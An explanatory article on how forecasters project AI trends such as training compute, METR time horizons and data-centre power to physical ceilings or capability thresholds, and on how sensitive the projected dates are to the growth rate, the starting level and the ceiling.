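# How analysis choices change the dates obtained by projecting AI trends to physical limits and capability thresholds

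## What does it mean to project a trend to a limit?

In trend extrapolation, a forecaster measures how fast a quantity has grown, assumes it will keep growing at the same rate, and calculates the date when it would reach a chosen level. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) rely on this method because several quantities they track, especially the computation used to train the largest models, have multiplied by a similar factor year after year. The chosen level can be a physical limit, such as the electricity available to data centres, or a level of ability, such as completing a programming task that would take a person a month.

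One trend that can be projected to a limit is the growth of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5e26 FLOP to train (a 5 followed by 26 zeros). Suppose that the largest training run grows fourfold every year, and that no run can exceed 2e29 FLOP. In a 2024 study of power, chips and other constraints, Epoch AI judged that a run of that size would likely be feasible by 2030.

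| Date | Largest run (FLOP) | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 5e26 | 26.7 |
| Mid-2026 | 2e27 | 27.3 |
| Mid-2027 | 8e27 | 27.9 |
| Mid-2028 | 3.2e28 | 28.5 |
| Mid-2029 | 1.3e29 | 29.1 |
| Mid-2030 | 5.1e29 | 29.7 |

The run passes 2e29 FLOP between the last two rows, in late 2029, about 4.3 years after the start. According to Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?*, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1e25 FLOP, almost 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. A run of 2e29 FLOP would exceed GPT-4 by about the same factor.

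### Why exponential growth makes a straight line

The right-hand column of the table gives the quantities in the middle column as exponents, so 26.7 means 10 to the power 26.7. The quantities grow by larger amounts each year, but their exponents rise by a steady 0.6. A chart with a logarithmic axis plots the exponents, so equal distances up the page represent equal multiplications. Anything that grows by a constant factor then appears as a straight line, which a forecaster can extend with a ruler. An ordinary axis is impractical for this because if the 2030 run were drawn ten centimetres tall, the 2025 run would be a tenth of a millimetre high.

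An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so an increase from 5e26 to 2e29, a factor of 400, is 2.6 orders of magnitude. A quantity's growth factor is the number it multiplies by in a year (here 4x), and its doubling time is how long it takes to double (here six months, since two doublings make a factor of four). Growth factor, doubling time and orders of magnitude a year are different ways to state the same rate. For example, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) lists the growth of training compute for leading language models since 2020 as 5x a year, as a doubling every 5.2 months, and as 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

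Logarithmic charts make large disagreements look small. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), an Italian magazine article on the arithmetic of training, puts GPT-2's training compute at 5e21 FLOP, while Construction Physics puts it at 2.3e21. The first figure is about twice the second, but the two points would nearly touch on a chart that spans eight orders of magnitude.

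### The crossing formula

The table is not needed to find the date. If the present level, multiplied by the growth factor once for every year that passes, has to equal the ceiling, then taking logarithms of both sides gives

years to crossing = log(ceiling / present level) / log(growth factor)

In the example, log(400) is 2.60 and log(4) is 0.60, and dividing the first by the second gives 4.3 years. Any base works if both logarithms use the same one. The calculation can also be done in doublings. A factor of 400 is 8.6 doublings, which at six months each also take 4.3 years.

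The formula has three inputs: the present level, the growth factor and the ceiling. None of them is a plain fact.

xAI never published the present level used here. Epoch AI worked it out largely from the company's public statements, which the institute describes as often vague, and puts the run at 246 million hours of work by an Nvidia H100, a common AI processor. The two figures are at least compatible. An H100 can perform about 1e15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 246 million hours at full speed would come to 8.9e26 operations, and 5e26 is a little over half of that. (Chips in a training run spend a good deal of time waiting for data and for each other.) For models in general, Epoch AI prefers to calculate from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Where developers disclose neither, the institute infers compute from benchmark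 scores, and when it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the answers were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

A forecaster must also choose which model to start from. Internazionale reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was trained with nearly 1e27 FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, credits this figure to the New York Times. OpenAI called the training run its largest so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A forecaster who starts from Astra begins at a higher level but more than a year later.

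Epoch AI's 2024 study used a growth factor of 4x. Elsewhere, Epoch AI recommends 4x to 5x both as a summary of the trend and as a baseline for future growth, before accounting for bottlenecks. Its current figure for language models is 5x, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. The ceiling is the least certain input because it is an estimate of what several industries could build in the future.

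The same arithmetic can also give the level a trend would reach by a chosen date. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world's data centres held about 20 million AI chips in August 2026 and that the number doubles roughly every nine months. The end of 2028 is a little over three doublings later, so they project about 200 million chips by then.

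Ceilings can also grow. The 2e29 figure describes what may be possible by 2030, and power companies and chip factories will keep adding capacity after that. If the ceiling grows by a constant factor each year, the denominator of the formula becomes log(growth factor / growth factor of the ceiling). For example, suppose a training run uses a sixteenth of the available compute, and that runs grow 5x a year while the supply grows 2.5x, which is about how fast Epoch AI finds the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing. The share used by a run then doubles every year and reaches the whole supply after four years. If the supply were fixed, this would take 1.7 years.

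### Ceilings and thresholds

So far the target has been a ceiling, a level that the trend cannot pass because of physics or limited power, chips or money. Many of the best-known AI forecasts instead estimate when AI will reach a threshold, a level of capability that people are interested in. Reaching a threshold does not affect the trend. For example, after a model that can do a month-long task, there will presumably be one that can do a six-week task.

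A saturation forecast estimates when a trend will reach its ceiling and flatten. Epoch AI has made one for the length of training runs, which has grown by about 1.4x a year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months make no economic sense, since a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and methods. If the trend continues, the training runs of leading models will reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. The interval is wide because a modest change in the starting run length shifts the date by about a year. At 1.4x a year, it takes four years to reach nine months from 72 days, which is how long Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, but three years from 100 days.

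Most ceilings in AI forecasting are given in gigawatts or H100-equivalents. Gigawatts measure the electrical power a data centre can draw, and one gigawatt is enough for roughly a million American homes. H100-equivalents measure how many H100 chips would match the computing speed of a stock of chips, which lets analysts add up processors from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and others. In January 2026 the world's AI chips totalled more than 15 million H100-equivalents and needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

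A timeline forecast predicts when AI will reach a stated capability, so it needs a measure of capability that can be plotted against time. One common measure is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes to do the work. The 80% time horizon is the length at which the model should succeed 80% of the time, so it is shorter. METR estimates both by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures on tasks of many lengths.

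A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, not to how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do any two-hour job, because the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the human whose time sets the scale is closer to a new hire or a contractor than to someone who already knows the project. Horizons in other fields can be very different. One of the main researchers behind the measure, writing for METR, puts them 40 to 100 times lower for using a computer by sight. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. The full title of METR's own account of its latest evaluations, *AI R&D-relevant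 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The METR researcher also names a capability threshold that was a target in the original time-horizon work, a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. A straight-line extrapolation put the crossing in 2030. The same crossing formula applies, with the threshold replacing the ceiling. A model with a one-hour horizon needs 7.4 doublings to reach 167 hours, which would take 3.7 to 4.3 years at that work's long-run trend of six to seven months per doubling.

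The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks, in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and other fields, into a single score. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Because this growth is linear, a forecaster can project it without logarithms, by subtracting the present score from the target and dividing by the points gained per year. A target 28 points away is therefore about two years off. An ECI score is harder to interpret in practical terms than a task of known length.

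### How a ceiling can delay a threshold

The two kinds of forecast are related because, over the past decade, capability has depended on compute. Internazionale illustrates this by giving three generations of OpenAI's models the same opening words, "Albert Einstein is known for". GPT-1, which took 1.8e19 operations to train, continued with a nonsensical telephone conversation. GPT-2, with about 300 times the compute, produced a biography full of errors. GPT-3.5, with 140,000 times the compute of GPT-1, gave a mostly sensible answer. More computation and more data have reliably produced better models, a regularity that researchers call a scaling law.

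If that holds, a limit on compute delays every capability that lies beyond it. Suppose, for illustration, that some ability needs a training run of 1e30 FLOP. If training compute grows 4x a year from Grok 4, a run of that size is 5.5 years away. If growth slows to 1.5x a year once runs reach 2e29 FLOP, reaching that point still takes 4.3 years, but the remaining factor of five takes another four, so the ability arrives after 8.3 years. A forecaster who extends only the capability trend, without considering the inputs that drive it, will miss this delay.

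Epoch AI has described one way AI progress could slow. Most of the world's AI compute is probably not used for the leading developers' models, so those developers can increase their compute faster than the total supply grows by taking a larger share of it. Within a few years, they may have taken most of the compute they can get from other uses. Their growth would then depend much more on how fast the world makes chips, and capabilities could improve more slowly unless chip production sped up. Epoch AI thinks that speeding it up would require dramatic economic changes, because capital spending on AI is already near $1 trillion a year.

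AI capabilities depend only loosely on training compute, though. "Training compute" normally covers only the final training run, not the experiments that precede it, as Epoch AI points out in an analysis of why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. Developers also find ways to get more out of each operation. If better methods reduce the compute that an ability requires, a ceiling that would have delayed it for years may hardly matter. A compute ceiling is therefore a reason to expect later dates, but we can't tell from the ceiling alone how much later.

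### What the forecaster has to choose

The formula gives a single date for any set of inputs, and two careful people with the same data can feed it different ones. They have at least five choices to make:

- Which years should set the growth rate? A fit that starts in 2020 and one that starts in 2024 need not agree.
- Which curve should continue the data? The usual choice is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Others are a superexponential curve, whose doubling time keeps shrinking, and a logistic curve, which starts out nearly exponential and then flattens into an S.
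- Where is the ceiling, and does it move?
- How far should one trust the latest measurement, which is often the least certain point on the chart and also the one from which the projection starts?
- Will growth stay constant all the way to the limit? Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, and a trend may begin to bend well before it runs out of room.

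## How far does the date move when one input changes?

The crossing formula divides the distance from the present level to the ceiling, measured in logarithms, by the speed of growth, which is the logarithm of the growth factor. A given error in the distance moves the date by the same number of years however far away the ceiling is, but an error in the speed changes the whole wait by a percentage, so it moves the date by more years in longer projections.

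### Errors in the growth rate

If a forecaster overestimates the logarithm of the growth factor by 10%, the real wait will be 10% longer than the forecast. The difference is about five months on a forecast of 4.3 years and two years on a forecast of 20 years.

The percentage applies to the logarithm of the growth factor. A factor of 5x is 25% larger than 4x, but its logarithm is only 16% larger, so the wait at 4x is 16% longer than at 5x. On slow trends, the logarithm changes by a larger percentage than the factor does. Raising growth from 10% to 15% a year increases the factor by about 5%, from 1.10 to 1.15, but increases its logarithm by almost half. A tenfold rise therefore takes 24 years at 10% growth and 16 years at 15%.

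### Errors in the ceiling or the starting level

If the ceiling is really *k* times higher than the forecaster thought, the trend has to grow by a further factor of *k*, which takes

extra years = log(*k*) / log(growth factor)

The same delay follows if the present level is really *k* times lower than the forecaster thought. The delay does not depend on whether the ceiling is three years away or thirty. A factor of two adds one doubling time, which is six months at growth of 4x a year. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute from benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and an error of that size would shift a date by about seven months at the same growth rate.

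METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which presented the original time-horizon results, defends its forecasts by arguing that even if the absolute measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the arrival time would change by only about two years. The arithmetic is right, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each.

The date is more sensitive to errors in the growth rate than to errors in the level. METR puts the growth rate at roughly one to four doublings a year. Going from a one-hour horizon to a working month takes 7.4 doublings, which would take 7.4 years at the slow end and less than two at the fast end.

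### The training compute example

The table below gives the number of years needed to grow from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP to each of three possible ceilings. The middle ceiling is the 2e29 FLOP from the earlier example. The other two are the ends of Epoch AI's range, which is based on how much power might be available to a training run spread across many US data centres.

| Growth factor | 2e28 FLOP (40-fold rise) | 2e29 FLOP (400-fold rise) | 2e30 FLOP (4,000-fold rise) |
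|---|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | 2.3 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| 4x a year | 2.7 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| 3x a year | 3.4 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| 2.5x a year | 4.0 | 6.5 | 9.1 |

If growth is 4x a year, a hundredfold uncertainty about the ceiling moves the crossing date by only 3.3 years, which is the main reason to take these projections seriously at all. The date is more sensitive to the growth rate. With the middle ceiling, a drop from 4x to 3x a year delays the crossing by 1.1 years, as much as raising the ceiling nearly fivefold.

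The two kinds of error also amplify each other. Slowing growth from 4x to 2.5x a year delays the crossing by 1.4 years if the ceiling is low and by 3.1 years if it is high. Across the whole table, the crossing date ranges from late 2027 to mid-2034.

### Slow trends and moving ceilings

Uncertainty about the ceiling widens the range of projected dates much more when the trend is slow. The outer columns of the table use a power range of 2 to 45 gigawatts, a factor of about 22. If a quantity doubles every year, that range spreads the date over 4.5 years. If it grows 15% a year, which is Epoch AI's central estimate for the power capacity of US data centres, the spread is about 22 years. Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 30% achievable, which gives a spread of about 33 years at 10% and 12 years at 30%.

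A fast trend can have the same problem if its ceiling is also rising, because the gap closes only at the difference between the two growth rates. In the earlier example, a training run that started with a sixteenth of the available compute used the whole supply after four years, with runs growing 5x a year and supply growing 2.5x. If runs grow 4x a year instead, it takes 5.9 years. If supply also grows faster, at 3x a year, the two changes together make it 9.6 years. With a fixed supply, slowing the runs from 5x to 4x would move the date from 1.7 years to 2.0.

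The projected date depends heavily on whether the forecaster treats the ceiling as fixed. Projecting a trend towards a rising ceiling means estimating a small difference between two large growth rates, so a modest error in either rate can double the projected time to reach the ceiling.

### Why the late errors are larger

Raising or lowering the ceiling by the same factor moves the date by the same number of years. At a central growth rate of 0.6 orders of magnitude a year (4x), a ceiling ten times higher delays the crossing by 1.7 years, and one ten times lower brings it forward by 1.7 years. Errors in the growth rate have asymmetric effects because the rate is in the denominator, so lowering it delays the crossing by more than raising it by the same amount brings the crossing forward. The next table shows this for the 400-fold rise, which takes 4.3 years at the central rate, by varying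 the rate equally in both directions.

| Error in the rate (orders of magnitude a year) | Wait if growth is faster | Wait if growth is slower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7 years | 5.2 years |
| 0.2 | 3.3 years | 6.5 years |
| 0.3 | 2.9 years | 8.7 years |
| 0.4 | 2.6 years | 13 years |
| 0.6 | 2.2 years | never |

Slower growth can delay the projected date without limit, but faster growth can't bring it any closer than the present. A forecaster who is unsure of the growth rate should therefore give a range that extends further after the central estimate than before it. If someone gives a date "plus or minus two years" and most of their uncertainty is about the growth rate, the later end of the range is probably too early.

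Average waits are also misleading. If a forecaster thinks 0.4 and 0.8 orders of magnitude a year are equally likely, the average of the two waits is 4.9 years, but the wait at the average rate is 4.3 years. A bell curve for the growth rate creates a bigger problem because it always gives some probability to zero growth or decline. In those cases the trend never reaches the ceiling, so the average wait has no finite value. The median is safer because the median growth rate gives the median date, as long as "never" counts as later than any date.

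### Farmer and Lafond's model of forecast errors

The errors so far were hypothetical. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) calculated how large the errors of an exponential forecast should be and checked the answer against the history of 53 technologies.

They treat the cost of a technology, on a logarithmic scale, as a random walk with drift:

this year's log cost = last year's log cost + drift + shock

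The drift is the steady yearly change, and the shock is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation *K*. With natural logarithms, a *K* of 0.15 means that the cost typically lands about 15% above or below where the drift alone would put it.

In a random walk, each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so the gain from an unusually good year persists. These shocks accumulate, making the forecast less certain with every year ahead, even if the drift is known exactly. Most people who fit a straight line to a logarithmic chart instead picture the points scattering around a fixed line, which would mean that after an unusually good year the next point should fall back towards the line.

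To forecast *t* years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the latest value and add *t* times the estimated drift, which is the average of the last *m* yearly changes. The variance of the error (its average squared size) is then

variance = *K*² × (*t* + *t*²/*m*)

The first term, *t*, comes from future shocks. There are *t* of them, they are independent, and each adds *K*² to the variance. The second term, *t*²/*m*, comes from error in the estimated slope. That estimate is an average of *m* noisy changes, so its variance is *K*²/*m*. The forecast multiplies any error in the slope by *t*, which multiplies its variance by *t*².

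The two terms are equal when *t* equals *m*, so slope error is the larger one whenever a forecast extends further ahead than the record reaches back. With five yearly changes in the record, the variance in units of *K*² is 5 + 5 = 10 five years ahead, 10 + 20 = 30 ten years ahead, and 20 + 80 = 100 twenty years ahead. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it rises from 3.2*K* to 5.5*K* to 10*K*.

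AI trends often have short records. A forecaster who measures growth from 2024 to 2026 has only two yearly changes, so a forecast four years ahead has a variance of 4 + 8 = 12. Starting in 2020 gives six changes and lowers the variance to 6.7, provided the underlying rate stayed constant.

If shocks accumulate and each point is exact, adding data points within the same years does not improve the estimate of the growth rate. Averaging successive changes cancels the intermediate values and leaves the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years. Fifty models released over two years therefore determine the growth rate no better than three models spanning the same two years. A regression that treats the fifty points as independent will report a much narrower interval than the data justify.

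The cancellation also means that the latest observation counts twice, once as the starting level and once in the slope. If that observation is too high by a factor of two, a five-year forecast from five years of data will be four times too high, because the starting level and the steeper slope each contribute a factor of two. The rule that a level error shifts the date by a fixed number of years holds only if the forecaster took the growth rate from another source.

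### How the model did on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond took most of their data from a Santa Fe Institute database of yearly costs and prices, and added a few series from elsewhere. The combined set covers products as different as transistors, polyester fibre, beer and DNA sequencing. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen.

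For each of the rest, they chose a past starting year, estimated the drift from the latest six years of data up to that point (five yearly changes), and forecast the cost in every later year they could check, up to 20 years ahead. Repeating this from every possible starting year gave 6,391 forecasts. Many of these overlap, so they also ran the procedure on simulated data to see how much variation chance alone would produce.

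The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as *t* + *t*²/*m* predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple model allowed. Farmer and Lafond could account for the excess by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next. A carryover of 63% matched the errors well at almost every forecast length, but they had chosen that figure to get the match, and estimates from the individual technologies averaged only about 25%. The series were too short to establish whether the model was correct in detail. Someone using the formula can double the variance, which makes the typical error about 1.4 times as large.

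Farmer and Lafond's forecasts also improved when they used longer records. They show this for records of up to 16 yearly changes and report much the same result for up to 35, although only five technologies had that much data. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, but few series were long enough to check this.

Farmer and Lafond compared solar modules with an imagined rival technology that cost a third as much in 2013 and was not getting cheaper. The price of solar modules had fallen by about 10% a year, with a *K* of 0.15, and there were 33 yearly changes to learn from. The crossing formula gives ln(3)/0.10, or 11 years. If the rival's cost stays constant, their error formula gives a 16% probability that solar is cheaper after about six years, 50% after 11, and 84% after about 24. Even with three decades of data, the range extends more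 than twice as far after the 11-year estimate as before it.

They also found that faster technologies are noisier. Across the 53 technologies, *K* was roughly three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, plus a small constant. They had no firm explanation, but suggested that investors may trade risk against return, or that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations. An error in the ceiling moves the date by fewer years when growth is fast, but if the shocks grow in proportion to the speed, the uncertainty they add to the date hardly shrinks.

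If the same relation held for training compute growing at 4x a year, a 4.3-year forecast based on five yearly changes would have a typical error of two to three years, depending on how much shocks carry over from one year to the next. This is only a rough guide because the fastest-improving technology in the sample, DNA sequencing, improved by about 2.3x a year, well below 4x.

### What later work found

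In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) forecast the costs of 51 technologies using experience curves, in which cost falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production doubles. Their forecasts were only slightly better than a plain time trend, even though they assumed that they knew future production in advance. Cumulative production usually grows along a smooth exponential, so it contains almost the same information as the date. When it grows at an exactly constant rate, the formula for the error again reduces to *t* + *t*²/*m*.

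Lafond and colleagues warn that their sample is probably biased, because the data came from published examples of experience curves. The warning also applies to the earlier test, which used nearly the same technologies. Both tests measure forecast errors for technologies already known to improve, so they don't show how often a promising trend turns out not to be one.

More recent evidence suggests that progress at the frontier is lumpier than a random walk with small yearly shocks. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used about 1.74 million product records to study the best electronic components on sale each year. They counted an advance whenever the frontier improved by more than about 26%. For the 29 capabilities examined in detail, 78% of these bursts of progress lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the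 first year supplied 79% of the total gain on average, though choosing windows that begin with a jump inflates this share. If AI progress is similar, projected dates will tend to be too early when the forecast starts just after a jump and too late when it starts just before one. Across 204 capabilities, the range of products on the market and the competition between manufacturers predicted jumps no better than the frontier's own history did.

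Some forecast errors have a cause that affects several related trends at once, and a longer record would not remove them. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts of energy costs, made from various past years, with actual costs in 2019. The statistical models did better than panels of experts: their ranges contained the real value more often and their medians were closer to it. But every method underestimated progress for almost every technology, whereas random shocks would have produced misses in both directions. Co-author Verdolini says the likely reason is structural change across the energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces, which affected many technologies at once. As one of the researchers cautions in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace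 of technological change*, the study covers a single period and a group of related technologies, so it is weak evidence that forecasts are too pessimistic in general. It is better evidence that errors across related trends can share a cause, which means that separate AI forecasts for chips, power and compute could all be wrong in the same direction.

Farmer and Lafond's variance formula also assumes that the forecaster has the right kind of model, and it has no term for error in that choice. *The structure of technological learning* compared several defensible ways to model how experience lowers the cost of electrolysers (machines that split water to make hydrogen). The projections differed materially even with the same assumed learning rate.

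Farmer and Lafond tested their formula only on costs, whereas most AI ceilings concern quantities such as operations, chips and gigawatts. In an appendix on solar power, they warn that production seems more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth. For projections of compute or electricity, the formula's result is therefore better treated as a minimum for the error.

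## How much power could AI get?

In 2024, Epoch AI judged that power would probably be the first limit on the growth of AI training, followed by chip production. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, the study behind the 2e29 FLOP ceiling, its researchers examined whether training compute could technically keep growing about 4x a year until the end of the decade. They considered four possible limits: power, chip production, training data, and the minimum time each step of a training run takes. For each one, they made a conservative estimate of conditions in 2030 and calculated the largest training run those conditions would allow. They left open whether developers would choose to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars this growth would require.

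The power estimate compares how much power one training run would need with how much one developer could get. The supply figure is far more sensitive to the assumed growth rate because calculating it involves a subtraction, while the demand figure is calculated by multiplication alone.

### What a 2e29 FLOP run would need

Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 4e25 FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but the networking, ordinary processors and cooling around it bring the total to about 1,700 watts per chip. The cluster therefore needed about 27 megawatts, or 0.027 GW.

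A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large. With the same chips and the same schedule it would need about 136 GW, more than three times the capacity of every data centre in the United States in 2024. Epoch AI expected three changes to bring this down:

- Better chips, by a factor of 4. The number of operations that AI training chips perform per watt had improved by 1.28x a year since 2010.
- Lower precision, by a factor of 2. Meta trained Llama with 16-bit numbers, and an H100 does about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit ones.
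- Longer runs, by a factor of 3. Spreading the same work over more days takes fewer chips at any one time. Training runs had been getting 20% longer each year, which would stretch Llama's 72 days to about seven months by 2030.

Together these make a factor of 24. The run would then need 208 times as much power as Llama's, or 5.7 GW, which Epoch AI rounds to 6 GW.

An error in any one of these factors changes the power estimate in proportion. If developers kept to 16-bit numbers, the run would need about 11 GW. The factor for longer runs also depends on the years used to measure growth in run length. Epoch AI used growth since 2010. It later measured growth of 1.4x a year since 2020, and six years at that rate would stretch a 72-day run to a year and a half. Capping the run at Epoch AI's economic limit of nine months gives a factor of 3.75 instead of 3 and lowers the power needed to 4.5 GW.

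Training compute has so far kept up with the assumed growth. At 4x a year, 4e25 FLOP in mid-2024 becomes about 8e26 by September 2026, a little below the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra.

### What one developer could get

On the supply side, Epoch AI first distinguished the power data centres use from their capacity, the most they can draw. US data centres used a little over 20 GW on average in 2024. They typically run at 40% to 60% of capacity, so their capacity was between 33 and 50 GW, and Epoch AI used 40 GW as its estimate.

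Epoch AI then chose a growth rate of 15% a year as its central estimate, within a range of 10% to 30%. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres, had recorded growth of about 20% a year in North America between 2019 and 2023, and developers' plans for 2024 and 2025 implied 32%. In Northern Virginia, the main US data-centre hub, demand had grown 24% a year from 2017 to 2023, but Dominion, the area's largest electricity provider, was planning for 10% to 15%. Goldman Sachs projected 15% for the whole country. Epoch AI's central estimate gave the Dominion and Goldman Sachs forecasts more weight than recent growth.

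At 15% a year, 40 GW becomes about 90 GW in six years. Other uses, such as cloud computing and internet services, took about 37 GW, and existing forecasts put their growth at 8% to 11% a year. At 8%, they would take 60 GW by 2030. That leaves 30 GW for AI, ten times what AI data centres had at the end of 2023.

No single developer would have all 30 GW. Epoch AI guessed that the company with the largest share might hold a third of AI capacity and might devote 80% of its share to training when a big run began. That would be 26% of the total, or about 8 GW. A 2e29 FLOP run would need 6 GW, so it would fit, though without much to spare. Uncertainty in the growth rates and starting levels widens the 8 GW estimate to the range of 2 to 45 GW mentioned earlier.

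### Why the range is so wide

The growth rate alone accounts for most of that range. The table below repeats the calculation at several rates, always keeping 60 GW for other uses and giving the largest run 26% of what remains. (Epoch AI's rounding turns the 93 and 33 GW in the second row into 90 and 30.)

| Growth of US data-centre capacity | Total in 2030 | Left for AI | Largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
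| 10% a year | 71 GW | 11 GW | 3 GW |
| 15% a year | 93 GW | 33 GW | 8 GW |
| 20% a year | 119 GW | 59 GW | 15 GW |
| 30% a year | 193 GW | 133 GW | 35 GW |

Raising growth from 10% to 30% makes the total 2.7 times larger but the power left for AI twelve times larger, because other uses take the same 60 GW in every row. At 15% growth, the total is almost three times the power left for AI, so a 10% error in the total causes an error of nearly 30% in what is left for AI. At 10% growth, the same error in the total causes a 65% error.

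The growth of other uses matters for the same reason. If they grew 11% a year instead of 8%, they would need 69 GW by 2030. If total capacity grew only 10% a year, that would leave less than 2 GW for AI, which is less than it had in 2023. The starting capacity matters less than one might expect, because if US data centres had more capacity in 2024, other uses were taking more of it too. At the central growth rates, starting from 33 GW leaves 29 GW for AI, and starting from 50 GW leaves 41 GW.

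A twelvefold uncertainty about the power supply shifts by only about four years the date when the largest training run outgrows that supply. On Epoch AI's assumptions, the power needed by the largest run grows about 2.4x a year, because gains in efficiency and longer runs offset part of the growth in compute. In a year-by-year projection of demand and supply, the largest run outgrows its supply in about 2029 if US data-centre capacity grows 10% a year, shortly after 2030 at 15%, and in about 2033 at 30%. The 2033 date is hard to believe because it implies roughly 450 GW of US data centres, which at half of capacity would use almost half as much electricity as the whole country generated in 2023.

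### How the estimate compares with late 2026

The International Energy Agency (IEA) published its *World Energy Outlook 2026* in November. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, the IEA puts the world's data-centre capacity at 120 GW and expects another 120 GW by the end of the decade, with three quarters of the addition for AI. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, the agency also tracks 93 purpose-built AI sites, whose capacity grew tenfold in 24 months to 17 GW in September 2026 and should reach about 50 GW when the sites are complete.

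It is easy to mix these figures up. Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*, for example, presents the 17 GW as the capacity of all the world's data centres, shortly before giving the world total as 120 GW. None of them has the same scope as the 2024 estimate:

| Quantity | Scope | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres, 2026 | World | 120 GW |
| All data centres, 2030 (IEA outlook) | World | 240 GW |
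| 93 purpose-built AI sites, September 2026 | World | 17 GW |
| The same sites when complete | World | 50 GW |
| All data centres, 2030 (2024 estimate) | US | 90 GW |
| AI data centres, 2030 (2024 estimate) | US | 30 GW |

Units can also mislead. Terawatt-hours measure the energy used over a period, not capacity, as Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) explains. The IEA expects data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030. That averages 114 GW over the year, or 48% of the expected capacity, which is within the 40% to 60% range that Epoch AI assumed.

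Growth rates are easier to compare across scopes than totals. Doubling in about four years means growing 19% a year, somewhat faster than Epoch AI's central rate of 15% for the US. The top of Epoch AI's range, 30% a year, looks unlikely given the world total. At that rate, the US would have 193 GW in 2030, which is 80% of the capacity the IEA expects worldwide. The US, China and the EU now hold 80% of world capacity combined.

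US projections can also be used to check the estimate. IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* projects that US electricity use will rise by close to 2% a year to 2030. Data centres should drive about half of US growth this decade, according to Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026). The US generated 477 GW on average in 2023, so 2% growth adds roughly 10 GW a year, including 5 GW for data centres. If data centres run at about half of capacity, they need 10 GW of new capacity each year. Epoch AI's central estimate was an extra 50 GW over six years, or about 8 GW a year.

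AI's own share is harder to check. On Epoch AI's central path, AI capacity grows 47% a year from 3 GW at the end of 2023, which gives about 9 GW by September 2026. The IEA's 17 GW would match that if half of it were in the US. But the IEA's figure leaves out AI servers in ordinary data centres. It is also an estimate of potential capacity, based on sources such as satellite images, so it may exceed the power the sites can draw today. The tenfold growth in two years is a poor trend to extend because the sample consists of large new AI sites, so its capacity had to start close to zero.

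The central projection for 2030 in the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) is close to the previous year's, even though five technology companies now spend more on capital investment than the whole world invests in oil and gas production. The agency attributes this to bottlenecks in energy and technology supply chains, which are holding back construction. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, also from the IEA, adds that the same bottlenecks make the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely.

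The IEA's outlook is not a ceiling on the power AI could get. According to Asianet Newsable, the bottlenecks that lower it include chip packaging and memory chips as well as power equipment. A shortage of memory chips would reduce the projected electricity use even if power were plentiful. Epoch AI's supply estimate has a similar weakness, because it used forecasts of what data centres would use as a guide to what they could use. Epoch's researchers acknowledged that this probably made the estimate too low.

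### Why the ceiling moves

Epoch AI assumed that the US power supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts forecast. Developers with enough money and time can make it grow faster.

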